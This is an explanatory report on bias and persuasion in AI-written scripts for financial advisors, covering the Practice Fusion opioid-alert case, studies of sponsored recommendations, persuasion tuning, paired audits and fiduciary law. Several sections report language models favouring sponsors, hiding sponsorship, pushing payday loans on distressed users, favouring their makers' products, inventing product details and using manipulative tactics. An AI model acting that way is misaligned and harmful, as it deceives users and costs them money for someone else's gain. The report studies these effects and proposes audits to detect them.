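Raising *w* does not fully solve the problem, because B's score stays above zero until *w* reaches 6. If A were missing from the system, B could still top the list even if the firm valued the client's dollar five times as much as its own. A firm that never wants to suggest harmful actions needs a separate rule to exclude them.

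Few firms have probably written down a value for *w*. They know their revenue from each product to the cent, but they have to estimate the client's benefit, which depends on what the client would otherwise have done. If the engineers leave out what they can't measure, they set *w* to zero without anyone deciding to.

### How a tilt gets in without anyone choosing it

The system can only rank actions that somebody has put into it. The client with $300,000 might do best to pay off a loan or open a savings account at another bank, but neither earns her advisor's firm anything, so probably nobody there has written a script for either. The system could therefore rank the firm's three bond funds fairly and still give her poor advice.

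The firm's library can have the same effect. Talking points that software builds from the firm's documents reflect what the staff have chosen to write about. If the annuity team has produced forty pages on the advantages of annuities and nobody has written about when to avoid them, the talking points will lean towards annuities, and each will have a credible citation.

A script can also bias advice by leaving things out, including questions. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) treats the choice of questions as a form of commercial influence in its own right. If a script prompts the advisor to ask about retirement income but not about debt, the advisor will find a need for an annuity and may never hear about the client's credit card balance.

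Some of the bias in a script may come from the language model itself. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, and separately to recommend one and say which they would pick. In 26 of the categories, the brand the models most often picked differed from the one they most often named. For banks, they most often named Chase but picked Ally Bank.

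Parikh traced the change in three open models whose makers publish a copy from each stage of training. It came mainly at the stage where a model learns which of two answers is better. Yet Parikh searched the 260,000 pairs of answers used to train one of these models and found only three preferred answers that named the brand in question. Nobody seems to have trained these preferences into the models on purpose. Parikh suspects that they come from the AI models that judge which answers are better, but has not shown this. The questions were very short, so a script based on a client's full record might show less of this effect.

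Usage metrics are perhaps the easiest way for scripts to become biased, because they look harmless. According to Cohen, AssetMark's Pape cited repeat use and traffic as signs that Talk Tracks was succeeding. This is reasonable for a new product, since advisors will not return to a tool that wastes their time. But if a firm uses these metrics to train the tool or select scripts, it rewards what advisors like to say.

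Suppose the software can offer two true explanations for a bad quarter. The first is that markets fell but have usually recovered in the past. The second is that the client's fund did worse than its index because of its fees. If advisors use the first explanation 80% of the times it is offered and the second 30%, a system that learns from usage will gradually stop offering the second. The client loses the more useful explanation, although no one at the firm set the software to hide the fees.

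### Practice Fusion

The best-documented case of a biased prompt involved medical records software, not a language model. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, supplied free electronic records software to tens of thousands of American healthcare providers and earned money partly from drug companies that sponsored alerts in it. The alerts appeared while the doctor was seeing a patient and suggested information to consider, tests to perform or notes to complete. Practice Fusion admitted the facts of the case in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020).

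The company began talking to an opioid maker in 2013. Prosecutors called the maker "Pharma Co. X", but Brouwer (2020), a reporter for the Vermont newspaper *Seven Days*, compared documents and identified it as Purdue Pharma, which made OxyContin. The two companies first discussed software that would check whether patients had a history of substance abuse. They dropped that idea and developed an alert to sell more extended-release opioids, which release the drug slowly and carry a greater risk of overdose than immediate-release ones.

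Doctors had become wary of opioids and were prescribing lower doses, which worried the drug maker. In March 2015, Practice Fusion pitched an alert aimed at patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release ones. Its staff estimated that the alert would bring in 2,777 patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. They knew it was unlawful to sell alerts on this basis, and one wrote in an internal email, "Don't include the ROI in the proposal." They added a research study to the offer, partly to make it look like a medical project.

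Under the contract, which took effect in March 2016, the drug maker agreed to pay $959,700. The project was to follow national guidelines and not encourage the use of the drug maker's products. According to notes from the first design call, however, success meant more prescriptions of those products. The drug maker's marketing staff reviewed drafts and asked for extended-release opioids to be listed among the treatments. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain or prescribing these drugs, approved the change.

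That same month, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, published guidelines recommending that doctors prefer other treatments to opioids for chronic pain and start with immediate-release opioids if they did prescribe them. Both companies circulated the guidelines internally but left the recommendations out of the alert.

The finished product went live in July 2016 and had three alerts. The first encouraged the doctor to record a pain score, the second suggested a detailed questionnaire about the pain, and the third called for a treatment plan. The doctor then chose from a menu of nine entries, including physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and "Opioid Therapy", with extended-release opioids mentioned in brackets. The menu gave all nine equal prominence, even for patients with less than severe pain who had never taken an opioid.

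No entry on the menu was false, and doctors could ignore the menu. Its influence came from the choice of options on it, as in the sepsis experiment, where physicians moved towards whatever plans the AI listed. The menu came last, after two alerts that made the doctor more likely to be thinking about pain.

In December 2016, Practice Fusion reported to the drug maker that the alerts had appeared in 21 million patient visits and that prescribing had shifted towards extended-release opioids. Its own data showed that these were the least effective of the treatments it compared, with only 39% of patients reporting less pain afterwards. A lawyer for the drug maker had reservations and considered pausing the program, but it continued until spring 2019, by which time the alerts had appeared about 230 million times.

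Practice Fusion admitted that the alerts led to additional prescriptions. The statement's evidence is that providers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. This comparison cannot show how many prescriptions the alerts caused, because providers who treat more patients in pain would see more alerts and prescribe more opioids.

The company paid $145 million, including a criminal fine of $25.4 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. It was the first criminal case against a vendor of health records software. The settlement also covered thirteen other sponsored alerts, but the claims about those remain allegations. The U.S. Department of Justice's agreement to defer prosecution records that Practice Fusion had not disclosed the scheme even after prosecutors demanded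 documents about the drug maker. The agreement required an outside organisation to oversee the company for three years, according to its parent, Veradigm (2020). Prosecutors later alleged that Practice Fusion had broken the agreement, and the two sides settled that dispute too, according to *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont).

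The payment was a crime under a law against kickbacks in federal health programs. That law doesn't apply to a bank that promotes its own funds. But a fund company could use the same method by paying a software vendor to add its product to a list of options, and neither the advisor nor the client would see anything odd. The public knows about Practice Fusion's emails only because prosecutors obtained them.

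### Sponsored products and house products

Practice Fusion needed months of meetings to design its tilt, but a sentence of instructions may be enough to tilt a language model. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as a flight-booking assistant for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but did not order them to. Each model had to choose between two flights, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much.

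Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The labs have since released newer models, so these rates may be out of date. In a related test, the user asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor. The researchers detected no false statements about either flight, but when the models mentioned the sponsored alternative, they concealed the sponsorship 65% of the time on average.

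Wu and colleagues also estimated how much each model's choice depended on the user's benefit and on the company's, which resemble the two terms in the ranking rule. Most models recommended the expensive sponsored flight less often when its extra cost was large relative to the user's wealth. They responded less consistently to the size of the commission, which ranged from 1% to 20%. So in many models, the mention of a sponsor seems to have mattered more than the size of the commission, although some already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly have increased the rate.

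On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. This difference is relevant to wealth managers, whose clients are mostly well off. Instructing a model to act only in the customer's interest usually helped, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. A firm therefore cannot rely on such an instruction without testing it.

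*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests with ten openly available models and two from OpenAI. The ten recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, but only 1.0% of the time if the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. An advisor could make the same request, although the table will not include options the software doesn't have. In another test, the user described financial distress and the model had instructions to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. The OpenAI models promoted them in all 200 trials, and the other ten in 958 of 1,000.

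These tests measure what models recommend, whereas *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measures what people choose. In the study, 2,012 frequent e-book readers each chose an e-book to receive, using either a search page or an AI chatbot. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

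| How readers met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral wording | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

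Putting sponsored books first made little difference, but having the chatbot argue for them nearly tripled the rate at which people chose them. The drop seen with labels could be due to chance. A free e-book is a low-stakes choice, and people would presumably resist more if their savings were involved. In finance, the advisor also stands between the software and the client and may recognise a poor product. But an advisor who earns more when the client buys it has less reason to look closely.

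Models sometimes favour their own makers without any sponsorship instructions. Anthropic's models recommended its assistant, Claude, in 92% of their answers to Parikh, while other labs' models did so in 15%. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models overwhelmingly associated positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives. In *The Quiet Bundling*, an experiment with AI coding programs, Claude built its maker's service into the software more than 80% of the time when free to choose. OpenAI's Codex almost always chose OpenAI's service but mostly switched when told the other service was better, whereas Claude did not.

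This preference does not extend to everything a lab's owner sells. Google's models recommended Google search and the Chrome browser less often than other labs' models did. A bank that rents a language model should probably worry less about the model favoring the lab's products than about it favoring the bank's own, since the bank supplies both the instructions and the library.

### Conflicts and beliefs that advisors already have

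Removing the script would not leave the client with unbiased advice. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained actors to financial advisors, posing as clients with different portfolios. Some chased recent returns, a mistake that benefits advisors who earn money from trading. Others held cheap index funds, which earn advisors little. The advisors failed to correct their clients' mistakes and encouraged them to chase returns. They also pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio.

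That study covered Boston-area advisors who serve less wealthy customers, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Most Advisors Caught Failing Clients in Research Sting* (2012), so it may not apply to private wealth managers. In a statement to Congress, Schoar added that honest advisors may struggle to compete for clients who know little about finance, because less honest advisors can lure those clients with exaggerated claims.

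Advisors may also give bad advice because they believe in it. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) compared the personal investments of Canadian advisors with those of their clients. An earlier version of the paper covered 3,276 advisors and 488,263 clients, according to CXO Advisory's *Ask for Advisor's Personal Investing Performance?*. The advisors also traded often, chased returns and preferred expensive funds when investing their own money. After fees, they trailed their benchmarks by about 3% a year, much as their clients did. They kept investing this way after leaving the industry, so they weren't doing it only to convince clients.

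A 2015 version of the paper, *Costly Financial Advice*, did find conflicts of interest, since advisors sometimes made trades that served only themselves. But differences in beliefs explained most of the variation in how much advisors earned from clients.

A script is unlikely to help if it comes from the same firm that pays advisors to knowingly sell expensive funds. But if advisors sincerely believe in expensive funds, a script that recommends keeping a low-cost portfolio could improve both their advice and their own savings. With AI suggestions, support agents and tutors learned to work more like experts, and *AI Financial Advice* (2026) cites several studies in which robo-advisors improved people's financial decisions.

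A usage metric could undo this benefit. Advisors who believe in expensive funds will tend to decline scripts critical of those funds. If the system learns from what they accept, its scripts will come to reflect their mistaken belief and spread it to colleagues who didn't have it. To correct advisors, a firm has to keep showing them some scripts they dislike.

Firms also have a selfish reason to treat clients well, because unhappy clients leave. Suppose a client's future fees are worth $10,000 to the firm in the earlier example, and *w* is 0. If more than 5.25% of the clients who accepted B later left because of it, the expected loss would exceed B's lead, and the system would recommend A. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that the better an AI assistant's service is, the more its users lose when advertising interferes with it.

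But clients leave only if they find out. Salvi and colleagues found that only 22% of the readers whose chatbot had instructions to persuade them noticed any bias. When the researchers told them which books were sponsored and again offered a dollar in place of the book, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points. Clients of a financial advisor may never be told this kind of thing, and poor returns have many other possible causes. The fear of losing clients probably protects clients better from obvious harm than from a small extra fee every year.

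### A paired audit

To test whether a system favours the firm, an auditor can change what the firm earns and leave everything else the same. The auditor makes two copies of each client's file. In one, the firm earns $600 from product B, and in the other it earns $50. The software writes a script for each copy, and the auditor compares the two scripts. The client's total cost must be equal in both copies, because a higher fee is a good reason to advise against a product. The auditor can keep it equal by changing only how the fee is split between the firm and an outside fund manager.

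The auditor does not need to know which product is best, since the firm's revenue should have no effect on the advice. In the earlier example with *w* at 0.5, B's score would fall from 110 to 0 when the firm's revenue dropped to $50, and the system would recommend A instead. With *w* at 1, the system would recommend A both times and pass. But it would fail if the auditor tried $800, because B would then score 140 against A's 135. The audit should cover the full range of what the firm might earn.

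Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the auditor also has to repeat the same prompt to measure that variation. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) did this in *Same Person, Different Advice* while testing a different input, the client's stated willingness to take risks. They asked seven models how much of a client's money to put in stocks, using 800 real household profiles and changing only that answer. The recommended share moved by 10.5 to 16.3 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When they sent the same prompt twice, it moved by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so most of the movement came from the changed answer.

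The direction of the changes also matters, because random variation should move advice away from the better-paying product about as often as towards it. If 500 pairs of files produced 40 changes towards that product and 12 away from it, the imbalance would be unlikely to be due to chance.

In *TourMart*, a paired audit of AI travel agents, Liu (2026) showed simulated travellers the same trip with either a message from a model that knew about commissions or a plain factual description. In 143 pairs, one traveller accepted the trip 7.7 percentage points more often after the commission-aware message. A second accepted it 3.5 points more often, which could be chance, but the difference was 3.0 points and statistically significant in a larger set of 270 pairs. Liu chose borderline cases, where a message could most easily change the decision, so the differences would be smaller across all trips.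 The two messages also differed in style, so sales language may explain part of the effect.

Liu explains that a firm's ordinary sales tests cannot replace such an audit, because sales rise just as much when the software persuades a client to buy a worse product as when it finds one that suits the client better.

An audit can also express the tilt in money. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) does this for AI shopping agents by varying a product's price against a seller's persuasive cue until the two balance. In the ranking example, an auditor could keep B unchanged and raise the client's gain from A until the system switched to A. If it switched at a gain of *x* dollars, then

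*w* = 105 ÷ (20 + 0.3*x*).

A switch at $633 would mean that the system counted the client's dollar as about 50 cents. This calculation works only if the system follows the simple rule and the auditor knows the chances of acceptance.

Small technical choices can ruin an audit. When Maier and colleagues first rebuilt the flight experiment, they measured a sponsored rate of 4.7% where they had expected about 65%, because the AI model grading the answers ran out of space before giving its verdict. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) found that repeating a test could reverse an effect. In a very small trial in that paper, a simulated seller told to press for profit earned less than one with ordinary instructions. An auditor should therefore confirm that the change in revenue reaches the part of the system that ranks the products.

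A system can pass a paired audit and still be biased. Once Practice Fusion's menu was in place, changing the recorded payment would not have changed any alerts. To find this kind of bias, the auditor has to compare the menu with independent guidelines, or with the draft before the marketers edited it. A model that responds to the mention of a sponsor but not to the amount would also pass, unless one copy of the file had no sponsor. If A is missing from the system, the script will recommend B whatever the firm earns, and only someone who knows about A will notice.

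No one seems to have published a paired audit of scripts for financial advisors. Clients and most advisors cannot run one because they cannot change the revenue figures in the system. The firm can run one with invented client files and its existing software.

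## What happens when scripts are tuned to persuade?

Tuning a language model for persuasion can make it more persuasive, but in the largest experiments it also made the model's claims less accurate. Accuracy fell slightly in some tests and a lot in others, and one sales company appears to have avoided the loss by also training its software to stick to the facts. Even a completely accurate script can persuade clients who should have refused. Most of the evidence comes from people chatting directly with AI, so it is uncertain how much of it applies when a human advisor delivers the script.

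### How persuasion tuning works

Persuasion tuning means training or prompting a model, or selecting among its scripts, to get clients to agree more often. Suppose markets have fallen and worried clients are calling to sell. Their firm wants them to stay invested, so its software writes a dozen versions of a script for its advisors. Advisors use different versions with different clients, and the software records which clients stay invested.

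The simplest next step is to keep the winning version and drop the rest, as marketers have long done with emails. The firm can also train the model to imitate the successful conversations. Or it can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how likely each reply is to persuade the client. The software then writes several replies at every turn and shows the advisor only the one with the highest score.

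Software rewarded for getting clients to agree can mislead them without being told to, because it gets the same reward whether a client learned something useful or got the wrong idea. In an invented example, 800 of every 1,000 callers would do better to keep their investments, and the other 200 should sell because they will soon need the money. Script X explains that markets have usually recovered, while Script Y starts by asking when the client needs the money.

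| Per 1,000 callers | Script X | Script Y |
|---|---|---|
| Should hold, and do | 720 of 800 | 680 of 800 |
| Should sell, but hold | 180 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| All who hold (what the firm rewards) | 900 | 720 |
| All who make the right decision | 740 | 840 |

The firm would keep script X, although script Y leads 100 more callers to the right decision. Script X contains nothing false, but the firm would choose it because it also persuades people who should sell not to.

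Let *s* be the share of clients for whom agreeing is right, *p* the share of those clients who agree, and *q* the share of the other clients who agree. The reward is the share of all clients who agree, *sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*, but the share who decide correctly is *sp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*). Tuning can increase the reward by raising *p* or *q*, but raising *q* harms clients. If agreeing is right for nearly everyone, as with a reminder to name a beneficiary, *s* is close to 1 and the reward is close to the share who decide correctly.

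The persuasive chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment would have earned a high reward, even though the sponsored books suited readers no better than the others.

### What tuning does to accuracy

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. To tune some of the models, they trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict changes of opinion. At each turn, the reward model picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates.

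In openly available models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. It raised a small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. In commercial models, the gain was about 0.6 points. The effect on accuracy also depended on the training method. Training models to imitate the most persuasive past conversations did not make them significantly more persuasive, but it made their claims almost 5 percentage points more accurate.

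Of eight prompting strategies, the most persuasive was telling the model to present plenty of facts and evidence, which worked 27% better than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. But under this instruction, the share of accurate claims by one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, the AI made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, instead of about one.

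The false claims may not be what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make things up, its accuracy fell further but it became no more persuasive. They found more support for the idea that errors are a by-product of whatever makes the models persuasive. A firm that wants honest scripts could therefore remove false claims and perhaps lose little persuasive power, but it would still have to find them, and a tuned script has more claims to check.

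El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied sales, which is closer to an advisor's work, but they used simulated customers. Two small language models wrote pairs of pitches for electronics products, and twenty customers played by GPT-4o-mini chose the better pitch in each pair. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning pitches. In another version, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments.

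Their abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. When one of the models, Llama, was trained on winning pitches alone, it won 56.3% of its contests against its untrained version, and the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.41%. When it was also trained on the comments, it won 55.9%, and the share rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. That 14% increase amounts to about three more misleading pitches across the 1,024 products in the test.

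The other model, Qwen, misrepresented products more often after training but hardly won more contests, which weakens the argument that winning more required deception. Real people preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 choices. One pitch from a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. The equivalent in an advisor's script would be a fund feature that is not in the prospectus. The study is a reason to check tuned scripts for invented details, but it does not show that tuning makes such details common.

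A firm can also train against such errors. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes Javo, a sales chatbot trained on 190,000 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply was followed by progress towards a purchase and the other by a stall or exit. Javo was also trained on 34,000 examples of keeping to a shop's policies and catalogue. A version trained without these examples scored only slightly higher on a sales test, 7.13 out of 10 compared with 7.01, but its success rate on a test of handling customers within shop policy was 58%, compared with 73% for the version trained with them.

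Tannenbaum then tested Javo on 100 websites with 14.8 million visitors. Revenue per visitor was 10% higher than without a chatbot. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's replies, compared with 0.56% for a general-purpose model in the same role. In 82% of conversations, Javo also asked what the customer needed before recommending anything, compared with 61% for the other model, so tuning for sales can make this useful practice more common.

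Tannenbaum runs the company that makes Javo, did not register the trial in advance and does not claim that the statistics were independently reviewed. The trial included three financial advisory firms, but Javo could only explain services and book consultations there. One check on customers' welfare was how often they returned their purchases, a measure that suits goods such as sofas better than investments.

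### How much of a script reaches the client's portfolio

Scripts can change how clients allocate their money even when they aren't tuned to persuade. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. Each employee then saw one of two AI recommendations and could change their choices. Two OpenAI models had produced the recommendations from identical information. The aggressive recommendation put 30% of the balance in a very high-risk product, and the conservative one put 5% there.

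After seeing the recommendation, 81% of the employees revised their portfolios. Of those, 95% moved towards it, on average by about half of the suggested change. Choi and colleagues scored every portfolio on a scale from the conservative recommendation (0) to the aggressive one (1). The two groups ended up 0.37 apart on average (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.43), so the gap between their portfolios was about 37% of the gap between the recommendations. At the same rate, if two scripts for our client with $300,000 recommended shareholdings $100,000 apart, otherwise identical clients would end up with shareholdings about $37,000 apart.

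The aggressive recommendation raised expected return and risk, with no detectable change in return per unit of risk. So people took on more or less risk depending on which AI model had written their advice.

Half the employees also saw a rationale for the recommendation, which made no detectable difference to pass-through (41% with a rationale, 32% without). These figures are consistent with anything from a slight reduction to an increase of about 20 percentage points, so they do not prove that explanations are harmless. The rationales were brief, and nobody had tuned them to persuade. The employees had a small bonus at stake rather than their pensions, the models date from 2024, and no human advisor took part.

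*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, in which people said how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated ChatGPT as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but average donations did not differ significantly between the groups.

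The likely reason is that ChatGPT adapted to the person. When the researchers posed the decision to it directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisors' £36. The pension recommendations were fixed, so they could not shift towards what each employee already wanted. A firm therefore cannot judge a script's influence by how much clients trust it. If the firm rewards client satisfaction, it may get scripts that flatter clients instead of advising them.

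*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the financial part, participants divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and the model argued for one of them. People who talked to the model were more likely to switch to the fund it favoured than people who read cards making a one-sided case. They were also more likely to stake a small bonus on their final strategy. The model could argue for either fund, so its success isn't evidence that the fund suited the person.

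### When a human advisor delivers the words

A human advisor may make a script more persuasive because clients trust people. Yang and colleagues gave 130 bank customers advice on 10 loans from their experiment with German bankers, described earlier. Customers had €100 to invest in each loan. The researchers told some customers that the advice came from AI alone and others that it came from a banker working with AI. After adjustment, the second group's final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often. On the four loans where both groups received identical advice, the second group's decisions matched it 79% of the time, compared with 68% for the first group.

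Yang and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to emotional trust. The bankers had not made the advice more accurate, and customers who followed it did not seem to do so because they thought it was better. Customers benefited here because most of the advice was right, but the same trust would also make them more likely to follow a bad script. They only read about the banker on a screen, so an advisor they had known for ten years could well have more influence.

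A client who hears an AI-generated script from her human advisor also usually gets no AI label, which might have put her on guard. Tannenbaum cites a 2019 field experiment on loan renewals in which telling customers at the start that they were talking to a bot cut purchases by more than 79.7%. More recent work on written messages, cited in the study described next, found that an AI label did not reduce persuasion. It is unclear which finding better fits financial advice.

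However, a human limits how much the AI can say. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters in text conversations with strangers. AI changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour coaching sessions, using a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their past conversations. After the coaching, the debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be chance.

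When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the number of claims it can make. This suggests that a drafted reply, which can be any length, would keep more of the advantage than a live prompt, which the advisor has to say aloud. The coaching result does not settle this, because the debaters practised with the AI beforehand and then wrote without it.

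In the same study, the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). If clients are no better at noticing, they depend on the advisor to catch errors in the script, and the advisor often misses them. The AI's persuasive effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. A client who was persuaded to buy an annuity may have to pay to get out of it if their opinion drifts back in that time.

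There is less evidence on sales staff who use AI. *SalesRLAgent* (2025) reports a 90-day trial in which 217 sales representatives worked with or without live AI guidance, including advice on handling objections. Conversion was 43.2% higher with the guidance, and customer satisfaction also rose. This effect is very large and comes from a paper promoting its own system, so it needs independent confirmation. The trial measured conversion, length of the sales cycle, deal size and satisfaction, but not whether customers bought something they needed. The Alibaba experiment by Ni and colleagues was much larger, but its 5,940 agents were not selling anything.

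None of these experiments tested whether clients are better off when human advisors use a persuasion-tuned script. A direct test would randomly assign advisors a tuned or an untuned script and have independent planners judge each client's decision without knowing which script the advisor had used. It would also have to follow the clients long enough to see who reversed their decision.

### When persuasion serves the client

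A good advisor sometimes has to persuade clients. If a 45-year-old client calls during a market crash to sell a retirement fund that she will not draw on for 20 years, the advisor should argue with her, because she may well regret selling.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two ways to persuade people. Rational persuasion gives them relevant facts and sound reasons and lets them think it over, while manipulation bypasses their reasoning, for example through false urgency or by playing on fear or guilt. In the experiment's conversations about public policy, Gemini used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of replies when instructed to, and still did so in 8.8% when it was only given a goal and told not to deceive. The extra manipulation was not reliably more effective. In the financial task, it strengthened existing preferences but did not significantly increase the number of people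 who switched funds or staked their bonus.

One possible criterion is that persuasion is legitimate if the client would endorse the method once someone explained it to her. This works well in easy cases. Our caller would probably not mind the advisor reminding her of the plan she agreed to when she was calm, or asking her to wait two days. She would object if she learned that the advisor had made up the claim that all the other clients were holding on.

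Tuned scripts are harder to judge because each sentence may be acceptable by itself. To explain such a script honestly, the firm would have to tell the client that it tried a dozen versions on thousands of clients and kept the one that stopped the most people from selling. She might accept this if the firm had checked that those people were right not to sell. She would be less likely to accept it if the firm had counted only the investments and fees it kept. Asking whether she would accept the explanation therefore catches this script, which a search for false statements would miss, but only if the explanation covers how the firm selected the words as well as the words themselves.

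It has weaknesses, though. A firm that guesses what its clients would endorse will tend to guess in its own favour. Asking clients afterwards is not much better, because their answers will depend on how the market has performed since. Clients may also approve of methods that serve them badly. In the donation experiment, people rated advisors who agreed with them as less manipulative, whether the advisor was human or AI. Showing that a method still works when people know about it is not enough either, because a warning and labels did little to make Salvi and colleagues' chatbot less persuasive.

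The advisor can avoid some of this guesswork by asking the client, while markets are quiet, whether she wants someone to argue with her if she calls to sell in a panic, and what kind of argument she would accept. The advisor then keeps her answer on file. The client can still change her mind, and the advisor should treat an instruction to sell differently depending on whether she is calm or frightened.

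Even real consent covers only the method of persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish between harmful methods of persuasion and harmful outcomes, and a fair method can still lead to a bad outcome. Suppose the client with $300,000 has invested it in shares and calls to sell after prices fall. The advisor could talk her out of selling with accurate figures and no pressure, in the way she had agreed to, and she could still lose the house she hopes to buy in the spring. So the note on her file also needs to include when she will need the money, and the script needs to take that date into account.

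## What does fiduciary law ask of a financial adviser who uses a script?

US law lets an investment adviser read advice from a script, but the adviser owes the client the same duties as if the advice were their own. The adviser must reasonably believe that the advice is in the client's best interest, and must remove or disclose any conflict of interest in giving it. An adviser who reads out an unchecked recommendation for the firm's own paid service would probably breach both duties. Brokers, insurance agents and retirement-plan advisers work under other rules, which also forbid the unchecked recommendation but differ widely in how they treat the firm's financial interest in it.

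In US law, an investment adviser is a person or firm that gives advice on securities for pay. The adviser is usually the firm, and the person on the phone acts on its behalf. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 makes investment advisers fiduciaries, but neither the Act nor the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces it, define what that involves. The main guide is the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), which draws together court decisions and past cases. The SEC chose a broad standard that could fit any kind of service over the detailed rule some commenters had asked for, and noted that the standard also applied to robo-advisors.

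A client and an adviser can agree on a narrow service, such as a single financial plan, but the client cannot waive the fiduciary duty itself. The SEC also sees "few (if any) circumstances" in which a contract with an ordinary client could lawfully excuse the adviser from liability that the client cannot waive. A clause disclaiming responsibility for what the software writes would therefore give a firm little protection.

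Suppose an investment adviser calls the client with $300,000 and reads from a script. The adviser points out that inflation is reducing the value of her cash and recommends the firm's managed portfolio service, which invests in shares and bonds and costs 1% a year, or $3,000. The adviser has not checked any of this. Nobody at the firm has asked what the money is for, so nobody there knows that she wants to buy a house in the spring.

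### The duty of care

An adviser has to understand the client before advising her. For an ordinary client, the SEC expects at least a reasonable inquiry into her finances, goals, investment experience and financial sophistication. Even if the firm did this years ago, the adviser may have to ask again if he knows of an event that could make the client's profile out of date. The SEC's examples are retirement and a change in marital status, and selling a house surely belongs with them. The adviser should have asked about the deposit that triggered the script.

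When a firm monitors accounts with software, each alert makes the adviser aware of a change and can therefore create a duty to ask. At UBS, the agents generate thousands of alerts a day. An adviser who had never noticed the deposit would have had less reason to call. If the adviser asks and the client misleads them, the SEC would not generally blame the adviser for advice that was wrong as a result.

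The adviser also has to investigate the investment well enough to avoid relying on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. The SEC held Larry Grossman, a principal of an advisory firm, liable for recommending offshore private funds to clients, and its 2019 interpretation cites his case as an example of inadequate investigation. Our adviser works for the firm that runs the managed service, so presumably need not repeat the firm's analysis of it. But the adviser should at least know what the service invests in, what it costs and how quickly the client could withdraw her money.

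Finally, the adviser must reasonably believe that the advice is in this client's best interest. Cost is one of many factors, which also include risk, liquidity, time horizon and exit costs. The adviser may recommend an expensive product if other factors outweigh the price, and recommending the cheapest one without considering those factors does not satisfy the duty. A firm therefore can't ensure compliance just by having its scripts always suggest the cheapest fund.

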